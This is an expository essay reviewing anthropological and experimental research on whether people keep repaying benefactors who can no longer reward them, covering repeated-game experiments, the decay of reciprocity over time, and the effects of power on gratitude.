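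The inequality has another weakness as an explanation of why people help. A patient who recovers shares with everybody, including those who didn't help, so a selfish neighbour would do best to let others feed the patient. This problem goes away only if each helper's own food makes a real difference to the recovery, or if helping improves the helper's reputation.

Sharing insures generous people against illness, but it doesn't always leave them better off. In simulations where people are ill in 10% of periods and each generous neighbour gives a patient 1 unit, generous high producers end up with 42% of the value that stingy ones do. When each neighbour gives 2 units, the generous do better. Early health data suggest that the Ache are sick on about 6.5% of days, which is below the lowest risk in the simulations. Insurance alone might not justify their sharing, though it may also bring other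 rewards, such as allies or mates.

### Help that creates no debt

Ayers and Aktipis (2025), in *Beyond transactions*, describe their research group's work with ranchers in southern Arizona and New Mexico, who call their system of mutual help "neighboring." The ranchers do not expect repayment for help after an accident, an injury or an illness, but more often expect it for help with predictable jobs such as branding cattle. The group found the same pattern in an online study of Americans.

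Ayers and Aktipis compare this to insurance against catastrophe. Nobody can foresee who will break a leg, so everyone gains if those who are able help those in need. The Maasai, cattle herders in Kenya and Tanzania, have a formal version called *osotua*. Osotua partners ask only when they truly need help, and give when asked if they can. In the researchers' simulations of volatile environments, both osotua partners survived at higher rates than partners who kept track of debts.

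These findings concern what givers expect, not what recipients feel. A rancher who wants nothing back may still have a very grateful neighbour. But the findings change how we should interpret help for a weakened benefactor. If ranchers would bring hay to any injured neighbour, then bringing it to one who once helped them suggests repayment only if he gets more than the others do.

The insurance account also doesn't settle whether people would keep helping a partner who is permanently disabled. A rancher who will never ride again has suffered the kind of misfortune the arrangement covers, and under the osotua rule he may keep asking for as long as he is in need. But he can no longer help anyone else, and the Maasai expect partners to look after themselves when they can. Families pass osotua ties down the generations, so his children might be able to give what he can't. Helping him could then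 still bring a return, which would make the help weaker evidence of gratitude.

### Old people who are still able, and those who are not

Old age is the most common reason people permanently lose the ability to provide. Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People* summarises anthropologists' comparisons of how tribal societies treat the old. Glascock and Feinman found that people in these societies typically count as old from their thirties or forties onwards, most often because their social or economic role has changed and rarely because of invalidism or senility. Many societies put people who have declined sharply into a separate category.

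That distinction turns out to matter a great deal. In a worldwide sample, Glascock found that about a fifth of societies killed some old people and that 84% treated them unsupportively in some way. Death-hastening fell mostly on the decrepit, meaning those who struggled with even the most basic tasks, while intact old people were much safer. (The Union of International Associations, which compiles an encyclopedia of world problems, gives somewhat lower figures from a comparison of some 95 societies that it does not name: 13 killed infirm old people and 9 abandoned them.)

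The 84% refers to societies in which some unsupportive treatment occurs, not to the proportion of old people who suffer it. Glascock also found that support and death-hastening commonly existed in the same society. Still, becoming decrepit doesn't change what a woman has already given her family. If her treatment gets worse at that point, something besides a debt for her past gifts must have been protecting her until then.

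Her family may still have felt gratitude. TED's *What it's like to grow old in different parts of the world* cites the geographer Jared Diamond's observation that people typically kill the old in societies that are nomadic or that live in harsh climates with few resources. A band that has to move camp may be unable to carry someone it loves. Among the Chukchi of Siberia, the old person may ask to die, and a relative who agrees could be acting out of devotion.

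The treatment of old people who are not yet frail seems to depend a good deal on what they still contribute. In *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, Baker and Jacobsen (2024) reanalysed data on 71 societies that Leo Simmons published in 1945. They built an index of good treatment, covering respect, distinction and family support, and correlated it with what old people did. The correlation was 0.43 with giving advice and information, 0.38 with directly productive work such as childcare and farming, and 0.36 with holding offices such as chief or judge. These are moderate correlations between societies, so they can't show what happens to one person who stops contributing. A society that respects its old people may also give them more to do.

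Old people can also keep property, and the power to punish, after their strength has gone. Simmons thought that property rights had often saved their lives. Sokolovsky writes that people in many tribal societies believe that ancestral spirits affect the living and that the very old, being close to death, have a special connection with them. A dying woman may call on the ancestors to curse a relative who behaves badly. A relative who believes this has more reason to fear her than when she was younger, and he may care for her entirely out of self-interest. Such a reputation can also put old people in danger, as it did the many older women whom Europeans burned as witches.

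Societies also teach the young to look after the old. In Baker and Jacobsen's data, good treatment of old people correlated at 0.45 with an index of favourable beliefs instilled about them, such as that they are heroes or children's friends. Their economic model explains this teaching as an investment by middle-aged parents, who use resources to give their children a taste for making gifts to the old. The children later give in proportion to the resources their parents used. In the model, a parent who has lost every other means of rewarding her children can still count on their gifts, because she instilled that taste while she was strong.

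## Laboratory games with a known or hidden last round

Outside the laboratory, people usually don't know when a benefactor will stop being useful to them, but an experimenter can tell two players which round is their last. A player who gives something up for her partner in that round isn't doing it to get more from him later, because he will have no chance to reward or punish her. She may be grateful, feel indebted, wish everyone well or have misunderstood the game. A motive that evolved without announced endings might also operate despite the announcement. The drop in repayment from the earlier rounds to the last one is a rough measure of how much repayment was aimed at future benefits.

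### Reasoning back from the end

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for either four or eight rounds. In the easier version, each player earned 51 points in a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator earned 22.

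In the eighth round, defecting earns a player 12 more points if the partner cooperates and 17 more if the partner defects, so a selfish player defects. Since both players can foresee this, selfish players should also defect in every earlier round, however many there are. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish and reasons in the same way. In 1982 Kreps and three colleagues showed that some doubt about this can make early cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Suppose she thinks her partner may cooperate until she defects. With such a partner, cooperating for all eight rounds earns her 408 points, while defecting throughout earns 63 + 7 × 39 = 336. If her partner always defects, cooperating in the first round and then defecting earns 295, while defecting throughout earns 312. Cooperating first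 would therefore gain her 72 points or lose her 17, so it is the better of these two plans if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 17/(72 + 17), or 19%.

The harder version raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator to 87 and cut that cooperator's payoff to 5. Students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner. The table shows cooperation rates from the sixteenth game onwards.

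| Version | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |
| Harder, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easier, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Harder, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |

First-round cooperation depended heavily on what the relationship was worth, but last-round cooperation was 3% or 4% in every version, as we would expect if nearly all the early cooperation was an investment. The two middle rows have the same required chance but different numbers of rounds, and Embrey and colleagues found no reliable difference in first-round cooperation between them. People seem to cooperate more in longer games because they have more to gain, not because they can't reason back through so many rounds.

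Embrey and colleagues also reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants. In the games of eight or ten rounds, cooperation in the last game people played ranged from 63% to 93% in the first round and from 0% to 27% in the last round. The 27% came from an experiment in which people played only two games.

With practice, most people settled on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy. They cooperated as long as their partner did, until a round they had in mind, and then defected for the rest of the game. In the new experiment, 60% of play fitted this pattern in the first game and 85% in the last. If a partner will defect from round 7, the best response is to defect from round 6, so the threshold tends to move earlier. In the easier eight-round version, the most common point of breakdown moved one round earlier every ten games. Similarly, a carpenter might see less of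 an apprentice from January if she is emigrating in March.

Games in which both players choose at the same moment probably understate how many people are willing to repay. Someone who would gladly return her partner's cooperation in the last round has to guess whether he will cooperate, and she may defect if she expects him to. Embrey and colleagues note that the last-round drop in cooperation could come from such pessimism as well as from the fact that there are no future rounds.

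### Answering a partner who has already cooperated

In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens (2018) had one player move first so that the second would not have to guess the first player's choice. For each of the two periods, they asked second movers to state in advance what they would do if the first mover cooperated and what they would do if the first mover defected. A coin toss decided whether the second period took place, and if it did, everyone knew it was the last.

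Mutual defection paid each player 25 points. A second mover who defected against a cooperator earned 50, and one who cooperated in return earned 37 in one version and 30 in the other. Repaying therefore cost her 13 points or 20. Each person played the game once and then another 15 times with changing partners. These are the choices in the last five games:

| | Larger gains from cooperation | Smaller gains |
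|---|---|---|
| Repaid cooperation in the first period | 35% | 21% |
| Repaid cooperation in the last period | 19% | 19% |
| Planned to repay in the first period only | 19% | 6% |
| Planned to repay in both periods | 14% | 14% |

When cooperation became less rewarding, most of those who had repaid only while future interaction was possible stopped repaying. The share who repaid in both periods stayed at 14%, even though repaying cost them more. A benefactor whose help loses value may likewise lose most calculating recipients early and keep a small core. But each version had only about 35 second movers, so that core was about five people in each.

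Reuben and Suetens chose the payoffs so that a selfish second mover always earned the most by defecting in both periods, whatever she believed about her partner. Repaying in only the first period therefore earned her less, yet experienced players still did it. Reuben and Suetens suggest that some were following a habit of building a reputation, which serves them well in everyday life, or that they cared a little about the partner but not enough to repay when there was no future. So people who stop repaying in the last period may not have been calculating when they repaid earlier.

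Habit could also explain some of the repayment in the last period, but a habit should fade as players gain experience with the game. Between the first game and the last five, the share who repaid in both periods stayed at 14% in one version and rose from 11% to 14% in the other. But sixteen short games may be too few to break a lifelong habit.

### Do people repay old favours?

In the last period of that game, the second mover is responding to a favour she has just received, whereas the carpenter's favours are decades old. To test their backward-looking and forward-looking rules, described earlier, Cabral and colleagues used a game in which people could repay favours from previous periods.

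In each period, a computer drew a payoff between −100 and 100 for each of two players, with the two payoffs adding up to between 0 and 100. One player might be offered −20 and the other 70. If both approved, they received those amounts, and if either vetoed, both got nothing. Approving a loss of 20 was thus a favour worth 70 to the partner. Because the draws favoured each player about equally often, two people who accepted moderate losses for each other both gained overall.

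Each game lasted at least six periods and then continued with a probability of 80% after each one. The 132 students played ten games. Some had a new partner for each game and others kept the same partner throughout. In half of the groups, the experimenters announced the last period of each game just before it began. The possible motives lead to different predictions:

| Motive | What decides whether a player accepts a loss | In an announced last period |
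|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Her loss and the partner's gain | She accepts as before |
| Backward-looking reciprocity | Her loss and the partner's past sacrifices | She accepts if the partner has been kind |
| Forward-looking reciprocity | Her loss alone, up to a fixed limit | She accepts no loss |

The fixed limit comes from comparing a loss now with the future exchange of favours that accepting it preserves. Suppose both players accept losses of up to 27 points and would stop for good if the other broke the arrangement. Averaged over all possible draws, the arrangement is worth about 6.8 points a period to each player. At a continuation rate of 80%, a player can expect four more periods, worth about 27 points in total. A selfish player should therefore accept a loss of up to 27 points but no more.

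Most people behaved as if they had a limit. Only their own payoff detectably influenced the decisions of 98 of the 132, while another 26 also took the partner's gain into account. The average limit was about 19 for people who kept the same partner and between 10 and 13 for those who changed partners. These averages are all below 27, so selfish foresight is more than enough to explain losses of this size.

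To test for backward-looking reciprocity, Cabral and colleagues scored each player's past kindness. Accepting a loss of 60 added 0.6 to the score, refusing a loss of 60 subtracted 0.4, and refusing a loss of only 10 subtracted 0.9. The partner's score significantly affected the decisions of five of the 121 people the researchers could analyse. At the 5% significance level, we would expect about six by chance. But this is a weak test of any one person's gratitude, because each player faced only about 36 proposals where accepting meant a loss.

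The announced last period is the better test. People who changed partners accepted 19% of losing proposals in earlier periods and 11% in the last. People who kept the same partner heard the same announcement, but for them it marked only the end of one game, and they accepted 23% before it and 24% after it. This is good evidence that the prospect of meeting again sustained many of the favours. The 11% is uncertain because it represents eleven accepted proposals out of 98, and some of those may have been altruism or mistakes rather than repayment.

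Cabral and colleagues favour the forward-looking account, but they did find some evidence that past kindness mattered. Among people who kept the same partner and were never told which game was the last, those whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five (a correlation of about 0.29). Cabral and colleagues call this "a more subtle way in which past kindness affects behavior" in the version they published in 2014. Gratitude could explain the correlation, but so could a wish to keep a kind partner's goodwill for the games still to come. The same people might therefore have stopped accepting losses once they had no more games to play.

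Reuben and Suetens, who also ran the sequential game, found a similar result in an earlier experiment, *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (2012). They compared how each person behaved with and without future interaction, and strategy was the most common motive for cooperating.

### A second meeting that came as a surprise

Announcing the end of a game can also affect how people interpret earlier kindness. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014), in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?*, studied this with a trust game. A sender and a responder each start with 100 units, worth about $3.50. The sender may send some or all of hers, the experimenters triple the amount, and the responder decides how much to send back. A responder who cares only about money sends nothing back.

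The 196 participants in Stavanger, Norway, each played with four partners and then met the same four again. About half knew from the start that there would be a second meeting. The others knew only that the experiment had a second part, and learned what it was after the first part ended. Both groups knew that the second meeting was the last.

| | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| **Responders who returned more than the sender had sent** | | |
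| Second meeting announced | 73% | 34% |
| Second meeting a surprise | 53% | 62% |
| **Sender's average gain or loss on money sent** | | |
| Second meeting announced | +48% | −22% |
| Second meeting a surprise | +5% | +28% |

Among responders who knew that they would meet the sender again, 73% repaid at first but only 34% did at the end. That was well below the 53% who repaid in the other group, where responders did not know of any second meeting. If only the instrumental repayment had disappeared, we would expect the rate to fall to about 53%. Johnsen and Kvaløy conclude that instrumental reciprocity had crowded out some intrinsic reciprocity.

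Part of the gap at the second meeting comes from which responders were counted. The percentages cover only those who received money, and senders in the surprise group relied more on what a responder had returned the first time, so they were better at picking people who would repay them again. But a gap remains when Johnsen and Kvaløy count all pairs, including those in which the sender sent nothing. The sender trusted and the responder repaid at both meetings in 35% of pairs in the surprise group and 26% in the announced group, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Their model, in which selfish people imitate good ones, predicts that the announced group would do at least as well.

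The experiment did not establish whether the problem lay with the senders or the responders. When everyone knows that a second meeting is coming, a responder can't show that her kindness is genuine, and a sender can't identify genuine kindness and reward it. In either case, the history of a relationship matters as well as its end. If a carpenter and his apprentice always regarded their exchange as good business, she may do less for him once he can no longer give anything back than would someone who had helped him without expecting to see him again.

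### People who repay without a future

Experiments so far suggest that a minority would repay even at the end. In *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025) first identified such people and then observed them in longer relationships. They recruited 1,074 students in Cologne and Bonn and began with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each student said how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. Repaying cooperation cost €10 if the experimenters drew that decision for payment. Forty-four per cent chose to repay, but only 7% cooperated with a defector, so most of this generosity was a response to the partner's cooperation, not general kindness.

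Kölle and colleagues classed participants as prosocial if they repaid and selfish if they didn't, then grouped them by type to play repeated games with a 60% chance of another round. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile for selfish players only if that chance is at least 67%. Even so, first-round cooperation averaged 72% in the prosocial groups, against 18% in the selfish groups. The gap was nearly as wide when the researchers didn't tell people how they had formed the groups. When they raised the chance of another round to 80%, high enough to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, cooperation rose to 85% in the prosocial groups and 40% in the selfish groups.

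A single choice about whether to repay when there is no future interaction predicts how people behave over many later games, so such repayment isn't just noise. But it is fragile in mixed groups. Groups that were about half prosocial averaged 35% cooperation, and their cooperation fell over time to about the level of the selfish groups. Most prosocial people repay cooperation and answer defection with defection, so a few partners who defect can make them look selfish. This may be why there was so little intrinsic reciprocity in the veto game, which had an ordinary mix of students.

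### How much repayment survives

We can divide the rate of repayment at a known end by the rate while a future remained.

| Experiment | With a future | At the known end | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embrey and colleagues, easier version, 8 rounds | 88% | 3% | 3% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, second meeting announced | 73% | 34% | 47% |
| Reuben and Suetens (2018), larger gains | 35% | 19% | 54% |
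| Cabral and colleagues, changing partners | 19% | 11% | 58% |
| Reuben and Suetens (2018), smaller gains | 21% | 19% | 90% |

The 3% is best treated as a lower bound, because those players had to guess what their partners would do. The 90% is high mainly because few people had been repaying to get something back later. The other three figures suggest that about half of repayment persists when no later rounds remain. Between a fifth and a little under half of people repay a favour they have just received from someone they don't expect to deal with again. A much longer experiment by Mao and colleagues, which Embrey and colleagues describe, gives a figure near the top of that range. In it, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays, and about 40% never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount.

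These estimates come from very small favours between strangers. In Embrey and colleagues' easier version, cooperating with a cooperator in the last round cost a student about 4 or 5 cents, and in the veto game a loss of 27 points was worth about 16 cents. Such small stakes make repayment cheap, but they also give the recipient little to be grateful for. The senders in the trust game were also risking money in the hope of a profit, which is poor evidence of good will. A person who repays half of such favours might repay nearly all of what she owes to someone who spent years teaching her a trade.

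The partner in these games is also no worse off than the player who might repay him, and he goes home with his money after the last round. An old carpenter who can no longer return favors still needs help the following week, and he can see whether it comes. Sznycer and colleagues found that need makes people more generous even to strangers, so people may give the carpenter more than the laboratory figures suggest. They may also give him less, because he will need help for years, whereas a player can repay her partner with a single payment in the last round. A closer test would take away one partner's power to send or withhold money halfway through, keep the pair together for another twenty rounds, and record how long the other kept giving.

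## Helpers who are no longer needed and recipients who gain power

Players in the laboratory games lost their reason to repay because they would not meet again. People who keep meeting can also lose that reason if one stops needing the other's help. Someone who has just moved house, for example, still sees the neighbour who carried the boxes but no longer needs help with the move. Psychologists have measured how people feel about a helper before and after the need ends, and have also studied two slower changes, the passing of time and a rise in the recipient's power.

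### When the task is over

In *Instrumentality Boosts Appreciation* (2012), Converse and Fishbach argue that appreciation for a helper depends on how much the recipient wants to reach a goal and how much she thinks the helper can contribute to it. If so, appreciation should be highest while the help is under way and fall once the task is over, even though by then the recipient has received more help and the helper has done more work.

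In their four experiments, recipients appreciated their helpers more during a task than after finishing it or concluding that the helper could no longer be of use. Both gratitude and indebtedness fell, whether the two people were complete strangers, had just met, or were friends.

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, describe what appears to be one of the four. Pairs of strangers entered data together, one reading it aloud and the other typing. Typists rated how much they owed their partner during the task and again a few minutes after it ended, and readers guessed these ratings. Typists felt they owed less afterwards, but readers expected them to feel they owed more.

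An earlier version from 2011, *Instrumentality Boosts Gratitude*, reports the same drop among real study partners. In an online discussion of it, Hugo Mercier suggested that gratitude is partly a message. Before help arrives, a recipient may need to show that she is willing to be in someone's debt, and afterwards both sides know what was given. Converse replied that recipients in the laboratory experiment had no way to communicate with their helpers. He accepted that people might express thanks during a task to encourage a helper, but thought this would fit his own account, since encouraging a helper is worthwhile only while you need him. He added that someone with a broken computer might think of buying the technician chocolates, then forget once the computer works.

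The drop happened within minutes, so the typists probably hadn't forgotten the help. The readers were also still able to read aloud. These experiments therefore come close to isolating the case in which a recipient outgrows her need for a benefactor who is as capable as ever. They also suggest that the carpenter and his apprentice will misjudge each other. She may have been most grateful in her third month, when she couldn't hang a door without him, but he expects her to be most grateful now that she can see everything he did for her.

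The recipients felt less appreciation, but they still felt some, and the experiments measured feelings over minutes, not repayment over years. Attention could also explain part of the drop, because a typist thinks about her partner during the task but may be thinking about something else a few minutes later. If so, her appreciation might return when something reminds her of him.

Chen and colleagues also describe six experiments by other researchers on how people decide what to give back. Helpers expected repayment in proportion to what they had given up to help, but recipients repaid in proportion to what they had gained. What the carpenter gave up to teach the apprentice stays the same, but she may come to believe that she would have learned the trade anyway, and so think she gained less from the help.

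### How quickly repayment fades

Chuan, Kessler and Milkman (2018), in *Field study of charitable giving reveals that reciprocity decays over time*, used fundraising letters from a university hospital system to study how the time since a patient's visit affects giving. The system sent the letters in batches, so everyone whose first visit fell in July or August 2013, for example, was due a letter on the same date in September. A patient who came on 1 July had therefore waited about two months longer than one who came on 31 August, and neither could have planned the delay. Chuan and colleagues compared patients within the same batch, controlling for the hospital and department they had visited. Nobody had assigned the delays at random, which makes this a quasi-experiment, but age, sex and marital status did not predict them, so they were close to random in effect.

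The delay between the first visit and the letter ranged from 24 to 132 days. Of the 18,515 patients, 0.83% (about 150) made a donation, averaging $49. Each extra 30 days of delay reduced the share who gave by about 0.25 to 0.30 percentage points, which is 30% to 36% of the average donation rate. With so few donors, the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval around the 30% figure runs from almost zero to about 60%.

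Supplementary tables by Chuan et al. give results for other groups:

| Patients | Number | Share who gave | Change in that share per extra 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 18,515 | 0.83% | −0.25 to −0.30 points |
| Cancer, heart and surgery departments | 6,257 | 1.29% | −0.74 to −0.78 points |
| Other departments that doctors rated | 8,495 | 0.62% | −0.02 to +0.12 points |
| Larger sample, including earlier patients | 149,817 | 0.61% | −0.09 to −0.11 points |

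In the larger sample, the estimated decline is smaller but more certain, at about 15% to 18% a month. The decline was concentrated among the patients with the most serious conditions. They gave about twice as often as the others, and a month's delay cut their giving by more than half. The other patients' giving showed no detectable decline.

Chuan and colleagues take this as a sign that gratitude is a "hot" state that cools quickly, because the people with the most to be grateful for showed the steepest fall. They also compared patients who had probably had better and worse experiences, for instance at higher-rated and lower-rated hospitals. The differences were mostly in the same direction but were too small to rule out chance.

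Several other things could have caused the fall in donations. Patients are unlikely to have simply forgotten the hospital, since the letter reminded them of it, but they may have remembered their care less vividly. Chuan and colleagues mention that seriously ill patients spend more on treatment and so may have less to give. Bills that arrive in the second or third month might also make patients feel less warmly toward the hospital. A few patients may have died or become too ill to answer, but this could hardly have halved donations in a month.

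The patients' need for the hospital probably changed too. More than three-quarters made several visits before the letter came, and those in the cancer, heart and surgery departments made the most. Someone who first came four weeks ago is more likely to still be in treatment than someone who first came four months ago. A patient still in treatment might give because she appreciates people more while they are helping her, as Converse and Fishbach would predict, or because she hopes for better care. Chuan and colleagues adjusted for the number of visits, but that doesn't show who still needed the hospital when the letter came. The decline in giving that they attribute to time may partly be due to patients needing the hospital less.

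Other studies also find a decline, but at very different speeds. Chuan and colleagues report that Burger and colleagues found in 1997 that people became 64% less likely to return a small favour, such as a free soda, over a week. Flynn found that employees valued favours less as time passed. In a field experiment by Becker and colleagues, a gift made people more willing to complete a survey after six months but not after eighteen. But the researchers asked the same people both times, and some may have felt that one survey was enough.

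Giving can't keep falling this fast for long. If it fell by 30% every month, only about 1% of the original rate would remain after a year, yet some apprentices still visit their old masters. More plausibly, giving falls quickly to a lower level and stays there. The flat rate among the less seriously ill patients is consistent with this, but they may have been giving for reasons unrelated to their treatment. To find out where the decline stops, the hospital would have had to send the same letter to people it had never treated and keep writing to its former patients for years.

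### Returning a favour in secret

A recipient who repays a favour when the benefactor will never find out can't be hoping for a reward from him. Whatley, Webster and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance*, tested whether people still repay in this situation. They randomly chose which of 166 undergraduates received a small favour, and then all the students heard a request. Some expected the person who did the favour to learn whether they had complied, and others expected that he would not. The favour increased compliance in both cases, although students complied more overall when they expected him to know.

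Burger and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2009. According to Meineri, Dupré and colleagues, people in that study returned a favour even when the person who had asked was absent. Both results are evidence against the idea that people repay favours only to gain something. They support the idea that people follow what psychologists call an internalised norm, a rule they keep because they would think less of themselves if they broke it.

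Meineri and colleagues offered some passers-by a gift, then had either the person who offered it or someone else make a request. The gift increased compliance in both cases, so some of the extra help was not repayment to the benefactor. It may have come from a good mood or a general sense that one ought to help. But compliance was higher when the giver made the request, and that difference is a better measure of repayment than the total increase.

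In the earlier example, the favour might make the apprentice kinder to everyone for an hour and kinder to the carpenter for longer. We can't tell from the secret favours how much longer, because the students had received them only a short time before. An internalised norm could survive a benefactor's complete loss of power, since it never depended on him, but Burger's earlier experiments suggest that for small favours it stops motivating people within days. The two findings are compatible, because people can repay a favour without hoping for anything in return and still stop feeling that they need to repay it.

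### Whether guilt or obligation should last longer

The two components of indebtedness, guilt and obligation, need not fade together. In the experiments that distinguished them, each of 108 participants faced 20 seconds of electric shocks at a time, and an anonymous partner could spend up to 20 yuan (about $2.70) to shorten them. Participants then decided how much of their own 25 yuan to give the partner. They believed that some partners knew repayment was possible and others thought it was impossible. In fact, participants could repay every partner, and a computer had set the partners' choices in advance.

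Participants felt more obligation towards partners who knew about the repayment. They felt more guilt and gratitude towards partners who thought they would get nothing back. Statistical analysis linked obligation to how much participants thought their partner expected in return, and guilt and gratitude to how much they thought their partner cared.

This suggests that obligation should fade first when a benefactor declines and stops expecting anything, since his decline doesn't change the trouble he took or his reasons for taking it. In a survey of 1,619 people by the same researchers, about 92% traced their indebtedness to guilt over burdening someone, and 39% to obligation arising from the helper's suspected motives. Guilt, the more common component, would therefore be the one that lasts.

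However, the experiments did not follow anyone over time, and the typists felt they owed less at the end of the task, when their partners had taken the most trouble and guilt should have been greatest. A feeling can change even if its cause doesn't, because it also depends on the recipient thinking about the cause. Obligation could also grow, since a frail carpenter may begin to expect visits that he would have been too proud to expect at fifty.

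Studies that measure indebtedness as a single feeling may miss such changes. *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness* (2025) had about 760 people recall favours done out of kindness or for selfish reasons. The helper's motive had a very large effect on gratitude and almost none on indebtedness. The shock experiments suggest that this is because a selfish motive lowers guilt but raises obligation, so total indebtedness hardly changes. Similarly, the apprentice could report for thirty years that she owes the carpenter a great deal, while what she means changes from a duty to return the favour to regret that he gave up so much for her.

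### Recipients who rise above their helpers

The recipient may also have gained power, like the apprentice who now runs a larger business than the carpenter ever did. *Thanks, but no thanks* (Anicich, Lee and Liu, 2021), which Anicich and Lee summarise for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, examines how power affects gratitude. In the acknowledgements of 1,272 articles published in an academic journal over 40 years, higher-ranking authors thanked fewer people. The researchers also analysed 136,215 comments among 12,681 Wikipedia editors and found that administrators, who have special editing powers, expressed less gratitude than ordinary editors.

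Because junior people may have more to be thankful for, the researchers ran an online experiment in which everyone received the same favour. The 283 participants played either a boss or a subordinate in an imaginary organisation. While each participant worked on a tedious writing task, a researcher posing as someone in the other role sent scripted messages offering to finish it. Bosses expressed less gratitude in the chat than subordinates did, and they also reported feeling less. In a further experiment, bosses expressed less gratitude because they felt more entitled to favours, while subordinates expressed more because they wanted closer relationships.

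This is good evidence that people's rank affects their gratitude for favours they receive while holding it. It is weaker evidence about recipients who gain power after being helped, because nobody in the experiment received help as a subordinate and then became a boss. A boss may also regard finishing a dull report as part of a subordinate's job, whereas the carpenter's job did not require him to find the apprentice her first customers. Some of the subordinates' thanks may have been meant to keep them on good terms with someone who could reward them.

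*How power corrupts relationships* (Inesi, Gruenfeld and Galinsky, 2012) offers a different explanation. It reports that powerful people were suspicious of kind acts at work and so felt less grateful for them. Such suspicion is often reasonable, because people do favours for the powerful in the hope of getting something, but it should apply least to favours done before the recipient had any power. The carpenter had little to gain by flattering an eighteen-year-old who couldn't yet use a plane. If cynicism were the whole explanation, the apprentice might value his help more as she rose and found other people's kindness harder to trust. She could still discount his help by deciding that he had only wanted cheap labour.

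Bartlett, Valdesolo and Arpin found the opposite in *The paradox of power* (2019). They asked people how grateful they generally felt and how far they agreed with statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say." People who felt more powerful also felt more grateful. Bartlett writes for SPSP that this surprised the researchers so much that they felt they had to test it again. In the last of three studies, they made some participants briefly feel powerful, and this raised gratitude too. Self-esteem explained at least part of the link, because people who think well of themselves find it easier to believe that others help them because they care.

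Bartlett attributes the disagreement to the studies asking different questions (Gonzalez, 2019, *Research*, Gonzaga University). Inesi and colleagues asked people how strongly they would feel compelled to return a co-worker's favour, while Bartlett and colleagues asked about gratitude in life as a whole. Anicich and Lee draw a similar distinction, noting that powerful people are more likely to agree in the abstract that they have much to be thankful for. A managing director could truthfully say that she is grateful to many people and still feel very little gratitude when her assistant stays late.

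The studies also measured different kinds of power. A person may feel that her friends listen to her even if she has no authority over them, whereas the bosses in the chat experiment outranked the person helping them. *Gratitude Depends on the Relational Model of Communal Sharing* proposes that seeing a relationship as one of shared concern leads people to feel gratitude, but seeing it in terms of rank or equal exchange does not. If that is right, general confidence could increase gratitude while rank over a particular helper reduced it.

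These explanations fit together fairly well, and they make the studies by Anicich and by Inesi more relevant to the carpenter, because he is a particular person the apprentice has overtaken. Her feelings would then depend on whether she still thinks of him as her old teacher and friend or has begun to see him as one of many people beneath her. The missing experiment would start with two equals, one of whom does the other a real favour. The researchers would then measure the recipient's gratitude before and after promoting her.

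### Favours that set a precedent

*Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* (Chen and Saxe, 2026) argues that a favour creates an expectation of return mainly among equals and strangers, though researchers usually assume that it does so in general. Chen and Saxe ran six experiments at MIT with 599 American adults. In one, participants read about everyday situations, such as someone buying coffee during a work meeting, and rated from 1 to 7 how much the two characters would expect each possible next step.

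| Description of the relationship | The same person will be generous again | The other person will be generous next |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 4.75 | 4.61 |
| Equal power, status or influence | 4.49 | 4.75 |
| Unequal power, status or influence | 5.25 | 3.48 |

When the two people differed in rank, one generous act set a precedent, whether the generous person ranked higher or lower. The pattern was weaker but still present when the descriptions used familiar relationships such as boss and employee or uncle and nephew, with ratings of 5.10 for a precedent and 4.67 for a return.

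In the last two experiments, participants made choices for money. They imagined visiting a remote society and met each simulated partner twice, choosing whether to give or receive in tasks such as carrying the heavier object. In the final experiment, the receiver earned two points and the giver one, and both earned nothing if they chose the same role. After a successful first meeting with someone of a different rank, participants had an estimated 76% to 84% chance of keeping the same roles, even if that meant giving again and earning less. With a partner of equal rank, the chance was only slightly above half, although switching roles risked earning nothing.

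So the apprentice may never have thought she owed the carpenter anything. He was the master, and his help may have led both of them to expect more help from him. When he can no longer give it, the arrangement ends and she has no debt to settle. That would look like ingratitude to someone who saw the relationship as an exchange between equals. But an expectation about who will help whom is different from gratitude, and a person can be deeply grateful for something she never expected to repay.

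The experiments kept each pair's ranks fixed, so they don't show what people expect when the ranks reverse. If the apprentice now outranks the carpenter, her first act of help might set a new precedent, so that after driving him to hospital once, she would be expected to do it again. Saxe told MIT News that following a precedent is easier than keeping track of turns, which people do when they want to keep a relationship equal. *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships* reports that people also expect others to return generosity to show that they want equality. A recipient who has risen could have this reason to repay her benefactor even if he is powerless. By letting him buy lunch and then buying the next one, she would show him that she doesn't look down on him.

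### Benefits too large to repay

The Roman historian Tacitus writes in the *Annals* that people welcome benefits as long as they seem possible to repay, but return hatred instead of gratitude when the benefits go far beyond this. His example is Gaius Silius, a general whose legions had stayed loyal while others mutinied. Silius boasted that the emperor Tiberius would have lost his throne without him, and Tiberius felt he could never repay such a debt. In AD 24 Silius faced a charge of treason and killed himself before the verdict.

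Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that receiving a benefit we cannot hope to repay leads us to secretly hate the giver if we think of him as our equal, and to avoid him as a debtor avoids a creditor. If we accept the giver as our superior, the benefit inclines us to love him. Hobbes reasoned that an obligation puts us beneath the person we owe, which is painful only if we weren't beneath him already.

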